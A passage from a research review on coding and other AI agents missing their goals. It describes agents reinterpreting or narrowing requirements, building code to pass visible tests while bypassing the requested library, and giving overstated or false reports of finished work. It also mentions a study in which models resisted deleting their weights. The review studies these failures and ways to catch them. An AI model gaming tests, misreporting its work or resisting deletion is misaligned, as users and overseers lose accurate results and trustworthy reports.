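4. It judged this "likely acceptable" and decided that "preserving" only required the existing fields to remain in the result. Field a would still be there, with a different value.
5. It wrote the code, which failed two of the 69 tests, so the task counted as failed.

The agent leaned toward merging before it had found an interpretation of the requirement that allowed it. It also didn't have to choose between preserving field a and preserving the error. In a later run with Wang and Zhang's intervention, it did both by keeping the whole original input and taking new values only for the failed fields. That version passed all 69 tests.

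### Four kinds of reason

Wang and Zhang sort the reasons into four types. The table illustrates each type with an invented requirement that a website reject passwords shorter than 12 characters. The counts show how many choices of each type two models reported in one run through the 113 tasks.

| Type of reason | How an agent might argue | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | "Reject" can mean showing a warning | 36 | 77 |
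| Narrowed scope | Nobody will change a password later, so only the sign-up page needs the check | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard | Ten characters are secure enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | Sign-up also has to be easy, so the limit can be lower | 13 | 23 |
| Total | | 90 | 227 |

GPT-5.6-Luna's 90 items came from 61 of the tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's 227 items came from 105. Openly lowered standards made up only 21% of GPT-5.6-Luna's items and 14% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's, so looking only for agents that admit to a weaker standard would miss most of the cases.

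The totals are less reliable than they look because the agents listed these choices in response to a prompt, which may have led them to mention options they would never have acted on. Wang and Zhang also counted items where the agent was still undecided, which do not yet meet the second condition. DeepSeek V4 Flash may have reported more items because it settles for less than the specification more often, or because it discloses more of these choices.

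Two other AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, labeled the items independently. One of the researchers then checked only the items on which they disagreed, so a mistake that both agents made would have been missed. The labels describe what the reports say, and nobody compared the reports with the finished code. In the 61 and 105 tasks, therefore, an agent reported the pattern, but its program may not have broken a requirement for that reason.

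*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 42,920 everyday coding-agent sessions at Meta and found that the agent had failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of them. That figure covers much more than agents settling for less than the specification, because it includes forgotten details and excessive editing, whether or not the agent had considered doing what the user asked.

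*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines the instruction files that software projects write for agents. Agents followed these instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they essentially never followed. Random forgetting would not produce this split, but it could occur if agents had a standing reason to ignore certain instructions or were unable to carry them out.

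### Asking for advice instead of mistakes

If an agent still believes its reason for a choice, it will judge the choice by that reason when asked to review its work, and may accept it again. Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, therefore begins with a different request, made just before the agent writes code. At that point the agent has made many of its choices but has not yet built on them.

The agent receives a message, apparently from the task's maintainers, who say they wrote the description and may revise it. They ask which requirements the agent has decided it need not follow exactly as written. For each one, the agent gives the requirement, its choice and its reason, but it doesn't have to say whether the choice is a mistake. The agent is now an advisor, and listing such choices is part of its job.

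SATISFIX then sends the agent an apology, explaining that the message did not come from the maintainers and that the task has not changed. It prompts the agent to list alternatives to each reported choice and plan how to check them against the description and existing code, without deciding yet. In a last message, it prompts the agent to carry out the checks, keep or change each choice, and finish the task.

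In the cattrs task, the agent reported that merging "violates a strict reading" of the requirement, but it called the requirement ambiguous and merging the simplest implementation. The reasons Wang and Zhang quote from this report do not include the aim that had prompted the switch, which was to keep the old error. A report written on request may therefore not give the whole history of a choice. Still, the report reopened the question, and when the agent reread the requirement, it concluded that it should leave the structured fields alone.

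Wang and Zhang compared SATISFIX with three methods of self-review, using GPT-5.6-Luna on DeepSWE. The figures are averages over four runs.

| Method | What the agent does in addition | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | Nothing | 44.25% | $0.64 |
| Self-Refine | Criticizes and revises its work over several rounds | 46.24% | $2.02 |
| DeCRIM | Checks its work against each requirement in turn | 44.25% | $0.65 |
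| ProgCo | Writes and runs a program to verify its work | 46.24% | $0.81 |
| SATISFIX | Reports its choices as an advisor, then rechecks them | 50.22% | $0.90 |

The rise from 44.25% to 50.22% is nearly seven more tasks per run. Based on the variation between runs, the gain over the base agent is about three times its standard error, though the lead over Self-Refine is less certain. DeCRIM's result is the most informative because an agent that checks the requirements one by one can still wrongly mark one as met if it takes "preserving" to mean "still present".

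SATISFIX also helped the two other models that could handle DeepSWE. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 53.32% to 57.08%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42.26% to 47.79%. On 51 hard tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, each of the five models in the study solved two to six more tasks with SATISFIX.

To find out which part of the method mattered, Wang and Zhang removed the parts in turn and ran each version once.

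| Version | Tasks solved, out of 113 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 56 |
| Advisor's report, but no request to recheck the choices | 54 |
| Ordinary self-review in place of both steps | 50 |
| Both steps, but without the advisor role | 49 |
| Base agent | 49 |

When SATISFIX dropped the advisor role and put the question to the agent directly, the whole gain disappeared. Single runs of the same method typically differ by a few tasks, so the two tasks lost by dropping the recheck mean little, and luck may account for some of the seven lost by dropping the role. The pattern across both tables is more convincing, since every version without the advisor role solved between 43% and 46% of the tasks, while the versions with it solved between 48% and 50%.

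Wang and Zhang attribute the gain to what the agent is asked to report. In the developer role, an agent that has accepted its reason for departing from the specification sees no mistake, so asking it for mistakes turns up nothing. In the advisor role, it is asked to point out where its plan differs from the specification, and it can do that while still thinking the plan is fine. Extra effort does not explain the gain, because Self-Refine took more steps and achieved less. Rereading the task does not explain it either, because the ordinary self-review also repeated the task description.

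However, the pass rates are not direct evidence that agents without the role reported fewer choices. The message could also have helped by hinting that parts of the description were worth a closer look.

The method depends on a false statement, and Wang and Zhang did not measure whether it changes how the agent treats later messages. Developers could avoid this by sending the report to the people who wrote the task. *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) shows why the writers might want such a report. Claude Code and Codex worked from a specification with three errors, including an invalid option and file numbers that were off by one. Codex followed the text literally and reported the problems, which gave the human operator a chance to correct the specification. Claude Code made its corrections silently, so the specification no longer matched the program. Claude Code also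 read the task more cautiously, which produced a cleaner but less demanding test.

### Where the second look helped

If SATISFIX works by exposing shortfalls the agent has accepted, it should help most on tasks where the agent reports one, and with GPT-5.6-Luna it did. On the 61 tasks with such a report, the first run of SATISFIX solved 55.7%, compared with the base agent's average of 47.1%. On the other 52 tasks, it solved 42.3%, compared with 40.9%. The tasks with a reported shortfall therefore accounted for about five of the six extra tasks solved in that run.

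The type of reason may matter too. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 14 of the 19 tasks in which it had reported a lowered standard, while the base agent averaged about nine. The gains for reinterpretation and narrowed scope were under 4 percentage points. An agent may find it easier to reverse a known compromise than to give up an interpretation it believes is correct. But with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gain for lowered standards was only 2.5 points, so the difference between types of reason could be chance.

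DeepSeek V4 Flash had more trouble when it reported many choices at once.

| Items reported in the task | Tasks | Solved with SATISFIX | Solved by the base agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 39 | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| Two | 29 | 65.5% | 47.4% |
| Three or more | 36 | 44.4% | 54.2% |

Wang and Zhang suggest that when an agent has made many such choices, its plan depends on them, so reopening them all at once helps less. *DeepRewind* (2026) addresses a similar problem in research agents. Unlike SATISFIX, its method records which claims, plans and passages depend on each commitment, so when new evidence overturns a commitment, the agent can undo only what depended on it.

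That would explain a smaller gain, but not necessarily a loss. The table may have contributed, because it groups tasks by the number of items from the same run whose success it reports. A run that was already going badly could have produced both a long list of doubtful choices and a failure. Since the base agent's runs were not sorted this way, the grouping would make SATISFIX look too weak in the last row and too strong in the first two.

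### Are these the excuses that managers make?

Two of the four reasons closely resemble strategies that Jordan and Audia describe in managers who revise a standard after a poor result. An agent that sees a conflict between requirements and sacrifices one to another acts like the hardware chain's managers when they gave customer satisfaction more weight than the return. An agent that reinterprets a requirement is doing something similar to restating a goal more abstractly. It changes "the value of the field stays the same" to "the field is still there", much as "an 11% return" became "a strong business".

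The other two, a lowered standard and a narrowed scope, fit less well. A lowered standard corresponds to managers simply lowering a target, which they also do when they are trying to solve a problem rather than protect their self-image. Narrowed scope has no direct counterpart, but it shares a weakness with the way managers compare their result to an imagined worse one, because both depend on a claim about events that nobody has observed. The managers claim that things would have gone worse, and the agent claims that certain cases will never come up.

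A larger difference is timing. The managers in the self-enhancing mode already know they have missed the target, whereas the agents gave their reasons before writing any code, so they had no failure to excuse.

People also distort evidence before they have a choice to justify. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found that they interpret new information in favor of the option they currently prefer, even if they had no preference at the start. This distortion was larger than the distortion after a decision, when people try to justify what they have chosen. *The Goal of Consistency as a Cause of Information Distortion* (2008) tested three possible motives: saving effort, widening the gap between the options, and making new information consistent with old. Of the three, the desire for consistency drove the distortion.

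The cattrs case follows this sequence. The agent came to favor merging, then interpreted the requirement in a way that fit that plan. A preference for one plan and a tendency toward consistency would be enough to produce this, even if the agent had no wish to appear competent.

Experiments with language models suggest that whose plan it is may also matter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. The model changed its mind in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. Simply copying the visible answer doesn't explain this, because on a very easy question the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted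 for its own.

The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden. So the presence of an answer in the text was not enough to produce the effect, and Gemma had to treat the answer as its own. This does not establish that Gemma has a self-image, because a model's earlier answer can be evidence that it had reasons for choosing that answer. Kumaran and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

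In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that GPT-4o has a functional analog of human selfhood. They asked the model to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then to rate him. Its ratings moved toward the essay's position, and moved further when they had told it that it could freely choose which side to write. They base their claim on this sensitivity to choice, which people also show.

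The commentary *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* objects that essays shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written them, and that small changes in a prompt can have large and odd effects. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, reject this explanation and present new data. Even if they are right, shifting an opinion to match an essay is very different from violating a requirement in a program.

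On present evidence, it is enough to assume that the agent treats a plan as its own, and nothing in Wang and Zhang's results requires assuming that it also has a self-image. The success of the advisor role fits both explanations. The role might work because reporting a choice no longer means admitting a fault, or merely because the report now serves the agent's assigned task.

An agent's commitment to a plan is also weak evidence that the plan is right. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal states partway through. The states were about as similar across runs on questions it consistently got wrong as on those it got right. Telling the model to commit to a strategy did not make it more accurate.

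Two experiments could separate the explanations. The first would adapt Kumaran and colleagues' test by giving a coding agent a plan that contains a loose reading of the specification, presented either as its own work or as another agent's. If the agent corrects the plan equally often in both cases, the plan's presence in its context is enough to explain the behavior. If it corrects the plan more often when it is presented as another agent's, ownership also affects the behavior.

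The other would change how the agent describes itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to. The statements expressed no preferences, yet models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Researchers could use the same method to train one copy of a coding model to describe itself as an excellent engineer and another to describe itself neutrally. In the radio-station experiment, students with a high opinion of themselves relied most on the flattering measure. If self-image matters for coding models as it seemed to for those students, the first copy should accept loose readings of its requirements more often.

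## Tests of how firmly language models hold a goal

Wang and Zhang could identify specification satisficing because their coding agents explained their choices in writing. Other researchers judge how firmly a language model holds a goal mainly from its behavior: which goals it picks, when it abandons one, and whether pressure or an obstacle diverts it from the goal.

### Choosing a goal and sticking to it

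*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each round, the player picked one of six potions as the goal, then guessed its ingredients and their order. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four. The game revealed only whether the whole recipe was right. After 144 rounds, a surprise test covered all the potions. Players earned nothing extra for learning recipes, so they were free to choose goals as easy or hard as they liked.

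| Player | Rounds with a two-ingredient goal | Rounds repeating the previous goal | Correct in free rounds | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 93% | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and kept brewing it. It settled for much less than most people did, although it had not lowered a target, because nobody had given it one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also repeated its goal, even though it almost never succeeded. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but asking it to think step by step raised its test score only to 32%.

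The researchers measured commitment directly with a second game, taken from an earlier study of people who persist too long. The player fills fishing nets, each with a single kind of animal. Each turn offers some crabs, fish and octopuses, and the player takes one kind. Taking the same kind as before adds to the net, while switching to another kind empties it first. Each full net earns a point. The offers change over time, sometimes abruptly.

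Suppose a net holds 100 animals and already contains 20 crabs. Each turn now offers either 5 more crabs or 30 octopuses. Filling the net with crabs would take 16 more turns. Switching to octopuses would mean discarding the 20 crabs, but would fill the net in four turns.

The researchers calculated how much a player would gain by switching at each stage, and found the gain at which that player was equally likely to switch or stay, called the indifference point. An ideal player's indifference point is zero, because any gain is reason enough to switch. A player with a positive indifference point holds on too long, and one with a negative indifference point gives up too soon.

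| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no indifference point because it switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each.

The assigned goal in this game was to fill as many nets as possible, and collecting crabs was only a means to it. People who miss a performance goal usually lower it, but here they too held on too long. GPT-5 held on even longer. It chose the best alternative about as often as people did when it switched, but it switched so late that it filled about two fewer nets. A coding agent that keeps working on a failing design can miss a requirement in the same way. Centaur made the opposite mistake and kept throwing away half-full nets.

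Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people in both games. Molinaro and colleagues note that the data from the original fishing study are public, so the model may have seen them in training.

### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, which is how far an agent's behavior moves away from its instructed goal over a long run. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, set a goal such as minimizing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agents then received news articles and client emails containing arguments for profit, but no instruction to change the goal. For example, the drift score would be 0.2 if an agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks without this pressure and 60% with it.

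All four models, all from 2024, drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the messages argued for the environment. Prompting the agents to ignore everything except the goal nearly eliminated this drift.

The stronger prompt did not prevent drift in the goal-switching condition, where the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterward. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of only 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters its only failure was not selling a few of its old stocks. The other models, too, failed to sell old stocks more often than they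 bought the wrong new ones.

A long first phase puts more text between the instruction and the decision, but it also gives the agent more of its own profit-seeking to imitate. Arike and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. First they replaced that whole phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one piece of text. Most drift scores fell sharply, so the amount of text alone explained little of the drift. Then they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be the most affected.

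This points to imitation, but an agent that copies nonsense can't trade and so gets the maximum drift score. The experiment therefore shows that agents imitate their own record, but it doesn't show that imitation leads them to prefer profit. Most correlations with the original drift scores were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

### Drift that one agent takes over from another

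Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the goal was profit, these models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had each model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

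Models had more trouble correcting inherited drift after a goal switch. When the first phase had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited. This matters for systems in which a stronger model takes over from a cheap one that does routine work, because the stronger model may treat the earlier record as a guide to what it should do.

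How often a model followed its system prompt did not predict how well it resisted drift. When a user message openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the most prone to inherited drift.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to consider how ill each patient was. Most models recovered from inherited drift there, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Models might have been trained to dislike the assigned goal, so a departure from it could be an objection rather than drift. The stock-market pressure experiment relied on a single drifting record, so the exact ranking of models is uncertain.

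Goal drift differs from deciding that less is enough, because an agent can drift without ever comparing a result with its goal and accepting the shortfall. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as emerging gradually from actions that each look plausible, which makes it hard for a supervising system to catch. The new goal also needn't be easier. An agent that drifts from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions still has a demanding goal.

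The unsold stocks could reflect drift, if the agent never thought about them, or a lowered target, if it noticed them and judged that buying the right new stocks was enough. In some runs, agents endorsed the assigned goal in writing and still fell short of it. GPT-5-mini stopped doing this when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. Menon and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been unsure what the goal covered, or may have interpreted it to suit their existing preferences. The second possibility would be reinterpretation, as with the coding agent that decided what "preserving" meant.

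### Effort compared with ability

A model that misses a goal may have done its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to allow for this by comparing what a model achieves with what its measured abilities should let it achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

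In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each measurement of a block is off by about 10%, but the model can measure any number of times, and the average of four measurements is typically half as far off. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of one block when that was the whole task. They then simulated the tower it would build with estimates that accurate. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm, and the model's real ones 16 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

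Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without doing so. Longer context did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

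In another test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or quit. Models that scored higher on goal-directedness were also more willing to rebuild, except for the Gemini models.

These scores are for models from early 2025 or earlier, which several newer generations have since replaced. The method is less dated, though it assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks and understands how to combine them. In three of the four main tasks, the models needed a hint that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best.

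More recently, researchers have looked for inability inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which also describes the experiment with the useless key, they trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The maps were blurred but usually put the agent and its goal close to their true positions. If the model's map shows the goal too far to the left, a step left may be a mistake on the real grid but still an attempt to reach the goal. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were correct on its reconstructed map.

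By that measure, more than half of what looks like weak commitment could come from errors in the model's map of the grid. That share may be too high, because a wrong move can match a wrong map by chance. The reconstructed maps also accounted for slightly fewer of the model's moves across the whole test than the real grid did.

### Comfort in place of an answer

A user writes that they have just lost their job, are scared, and have two months of savings, and asks what to do first. A useful reply acknowledges the fear and tells them to file for unemployment benefits that day and work out their monthly spending. Another reply tells them to take their time and lean on friends, but gives no practical steps. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call the second reply's failure goal displacement, borrowing a term from the sociology of organizations.

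Ariel and Laban applied a deletion test to 4,134 replies by 18 models to 230 invented requests. In this test, a rater mentally removes every sentence that only offers support and checks whether the rest still answers the question. In 130 of the requests, some fact, such as an eligibility deadline, rules out the obvious answer, and in half of those the user is also distressed.

Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never displaced the goal on these 130 requests. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, had the highest rate, displacing it in 37.7% of its replies, and GPT-4o did so in 17.0%. Requests with neither an awkward fact nor distress produced almost no displacement (0.7%), so warmth alone was not the cause.

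Models also made the opposite error, offering unrequested solutions when the user wanted only sympathy. Across 35 such requests, Mistral 7B did this 41.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 never displaced a practical goal but made this error 22.9% of the time. A model that always supplies practical steps may therefore just have a habit that usually suits the user's goal.

Goal displacement also differs from sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Among 80 replies that human raters scored for both, 28 were sycophantic and 6 displaced the goal, but only 3 did both. For example, a reply can praise a bad plan and still list the steps the plan requires.

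Training can reduce displacement. Ariel and Laban compared successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on requests that combined distress with an awkward fact. The displacement rate was 52.3% after training on example answers and fell to 13.8% after further training on preferences between answers. AI judges scored these replies, and in the main study such judges agreed only moderately with outside human raters about displacement.

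### When the planned route is blocked

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions for answering them. In the test condition, the system disabled a function the agent had planned to use and told the agent to try another. A different combination of functions always led to the same answer, so the agent did not need to lower its target.

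Accuracy nevertheless fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. Three open-weight models lost between 39% and 45% of their accuracy. Larger models answered more questions, but their accuracy fell in the same way. All of these models are now old, and the researchers did not systematically test reasoning models.

Most of the failures look like inability. In 53% to 66% of them, the agent's searches never returned the right function. When the prompt contained only the functions the question needed, Qwen 2.5, one of the open-weight models, lost little accuracy. But in another 12% to 26% of failures, the right function appeared in the search results and the agent never used it.

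Wang and colleagues also made some questions impossible to answer by supplying only irrelevant functions. Llama 3.3 often recognized this and correctly stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying until it ran out of turns.

### Three explanations for a missed goal

In each of these tests, an agent can fall short because it cannot do better, because the instruction no longer guides it, or because it has come to accept a lower standard.

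| Test | Inability | Loss of the instruction | Changed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing nets | Misjudges the gain from switching | Treats finishing this net as the whole task | Counts slow progress as good enough |
| Investment fund | Can't work out what to sell | Continues the pattern of earlier trades | Counts the right new purchases as enough |
| Block towers | Can't combine measuring with building | Loses sight of height while building | Accepts one rough measurement |
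| Advice | Doesn't know the practical steps | Responds to the fear and overlooks the question | Treats reassurance as an adequate answer |
| Blocked route | Can't find another function | Stops working on the original question | Accepts a partial answer |

Inability is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can give the agent the part it missed as a separate task, as Everitt and colleagues did. GPT-4o mini's advice is also evidence against a general lack of ability. It displaced the goal in 52.3% of requests that included an awkward fact but no distress, and in only 12.3% of requests that included both.

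An agent can lose an instruction when a system shortens its history to save space, as systems often do. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that this can silently erase material. Agents can also fail to use an instruction they still have. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" and invited the agent to ask what it should do. In a household simulation, GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses. The share was 99.7% when the situation suggested an obvious next step, and 28.9% when it left a choice open.

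The same study trained a small model to restate its task before acting. When told to put two cellphones in a safe, the model restated the task correctly but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the recorded run for a different task had done. Asking an agent to state its goal is therefore a weak test of whether it still follows that goal. Arike and colleagues did find that models that drifted more also misstated their goal more often, but many of the newer models that inherited drift could identify the right goal.

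A changed standard is the hardest explanation to establish, though Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about measurements is close to written evidence of one. It could also explain why encouragement had an effect, since telling a model to "really go for it" gives it no new ability or information about the task. But the requirements didn't specify how often to measure, so the model may have set its own standard low from the start.

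Researchers could combine these checks by returning to the point where a run went wrong. They would give one copy of the agent the missed step on its own, repeat the original instruction to a second, and tell a third exactly what result would count as sufficient. If all three failed, that would suggest the agent could not do the step. If only the first failed, the cause would be unclear. Otherwise, if the second succeeded, the instruction had probably lost its influence on the agent. If the second failed and the third succeeded, the agent had probably been working to a lower standard or had misunderstood the original one, and its written reasoning might show which.

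## What working agents deliver and what they report

Agents that fail at long programming jobs usually stop with time to spare. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine recent models 69 tasks, such as writing an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updating it for each new version. Each task had 5 to 15 steps. The agent had at least two hours per step and started from the code it had left at the end of the previous step. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the nine, got every step right in only 18.5% of its runs. But just 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the models the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the time available.

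The agents' final reports give some idea of why they stopped. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no gap. In another 26%, it listed specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. It gave the time limit as a reason in only 3%, and it left no report in the rest. More time might not have helped, since passing and failing attempts at the same step took about the same time.

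Agents typically stopped once the public tests, or tests they had written themselves, passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Two public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 hidden tests. An agent's own tests can be worse, because they depend on how it read the requirements. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written, although the specification in its workspace gave the correct order. Other attempts that passed these steps were more likely to have used an independent check, such as an established test suite or a comparison with the original program.

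*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' self-written tests were a weak guide to whether their code worked. Ten agents built 73 software features in stages, without learning whether earlier stages had passed. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their last test passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behavior, barely better than the 50.4% for all stages. The pass rate dropped to 24.5% when the previous stage had failed, and the agents almost never noticed that failure.

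Wider test coverage helped only a little. When an agent's tests covered every acceptance criterion, 54.9% of stages passed. The researchers examined 60 failures in which the tests had covered every criterion and passed, and no error had carried over from an earlier stage. In 46 of them, the specifications stated or implied the correct behavior, but the agent's tests expected the wrong results.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, suggest one reason. They gave agents a specification and a program, and asked them to write checks that would accept any program that met the specification and reject any that violated it. None of the four agents succeeded on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The checks tended to reflect what the program did instead of what the specification required. When the program violated the specification, success rates fell by 19 to 31 percentage points.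 An agent that tests its own code is in a similar position, because the code may already contain its misreading of the specification.

Agents also explained away failing tests. In the FEATUREARC study, 367 stages ended on a failing self-written test, and in 321 of them the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had checked this by running the test on the original code in only 23 cases, so agents rarely had the evidence to know whether their explanations were right. Some probably were, since 45.2% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests anyway.

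### Building to the test

These studies compare agents that chose their own checks. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) kept the task the same and varied the checks. Agents received a working data table written for one web framework and had to rebuild it for another as a library of reusable parts. The instructions explicitly ruled out a self-contained demo. The study used 222 tests of the table's behavior, which ran on a demo application because a library does nothing visible until a program uses it. In two of the three conditions, agents could run these tests as they worked, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

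| Agent | Access to the tests | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs in which the demo bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with a warning that they were not the goal | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with looser instructions | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the warning | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
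| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with looser instructions | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries. They relied on unit tests of separate pieces of code, which did not cover what happens when someone clicks on the table. One Claude run considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those, the demo contained its own version of functions such as sorting and selection, while the library's version was unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. Switching off column resizing in one GPT-5.5 library changed no result, but doing so in a Claude library that the demo used broke 12 of the 29 resizing tests. In the only low-scoring run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests, and it produced a genuine library.

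A correct library would pass all of the tests, but the tests couldn't show where the code was. At least one agent narrowed its target deliberately, planning to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent reported that it had built standalone parts for the table, including sorting and selection, when it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. Ma and colleagues leave open whether agents that make such reports notice that the reports don't match the code. With 18 runs on one task, the experiment shows that agents can behave this way but not how often they do.

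The tests also affected work they didn't cover. All three Claude runs without the tests included a file for publishing the library and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. The six Claude runs with the tests included neither, even when the library worked.

### Overstated reports

Someone who has delegated hours of work to an agent may have little besides the agent's report to judge the work by. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 such claims, some in more than one category.

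| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| It misreported an action, a number or the result of a check | 45 | 13.3% |
| It gave a faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| It credited work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

In 110 of the 235 claims that overstated success, the agent said the work was more complete than it was. In one case, a developer wanted a text field replaced by a dropdown menu. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the program still compiled, and reported, "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still used text fields. In 71 claims, the agent promised behavior that failed under some condition the task covered. In 56, it treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. For example, an agent tested a plugin against a simulated client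 and assured the user that it should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

These cases are not a random sample, because someone had to notice the problem and the agent had to admit it. In a separate sample of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). That percentage includes reports on completed work, such as one from an agent that created four files but miscounted the total, so it doesn't measure how many tasks were left unfinished.

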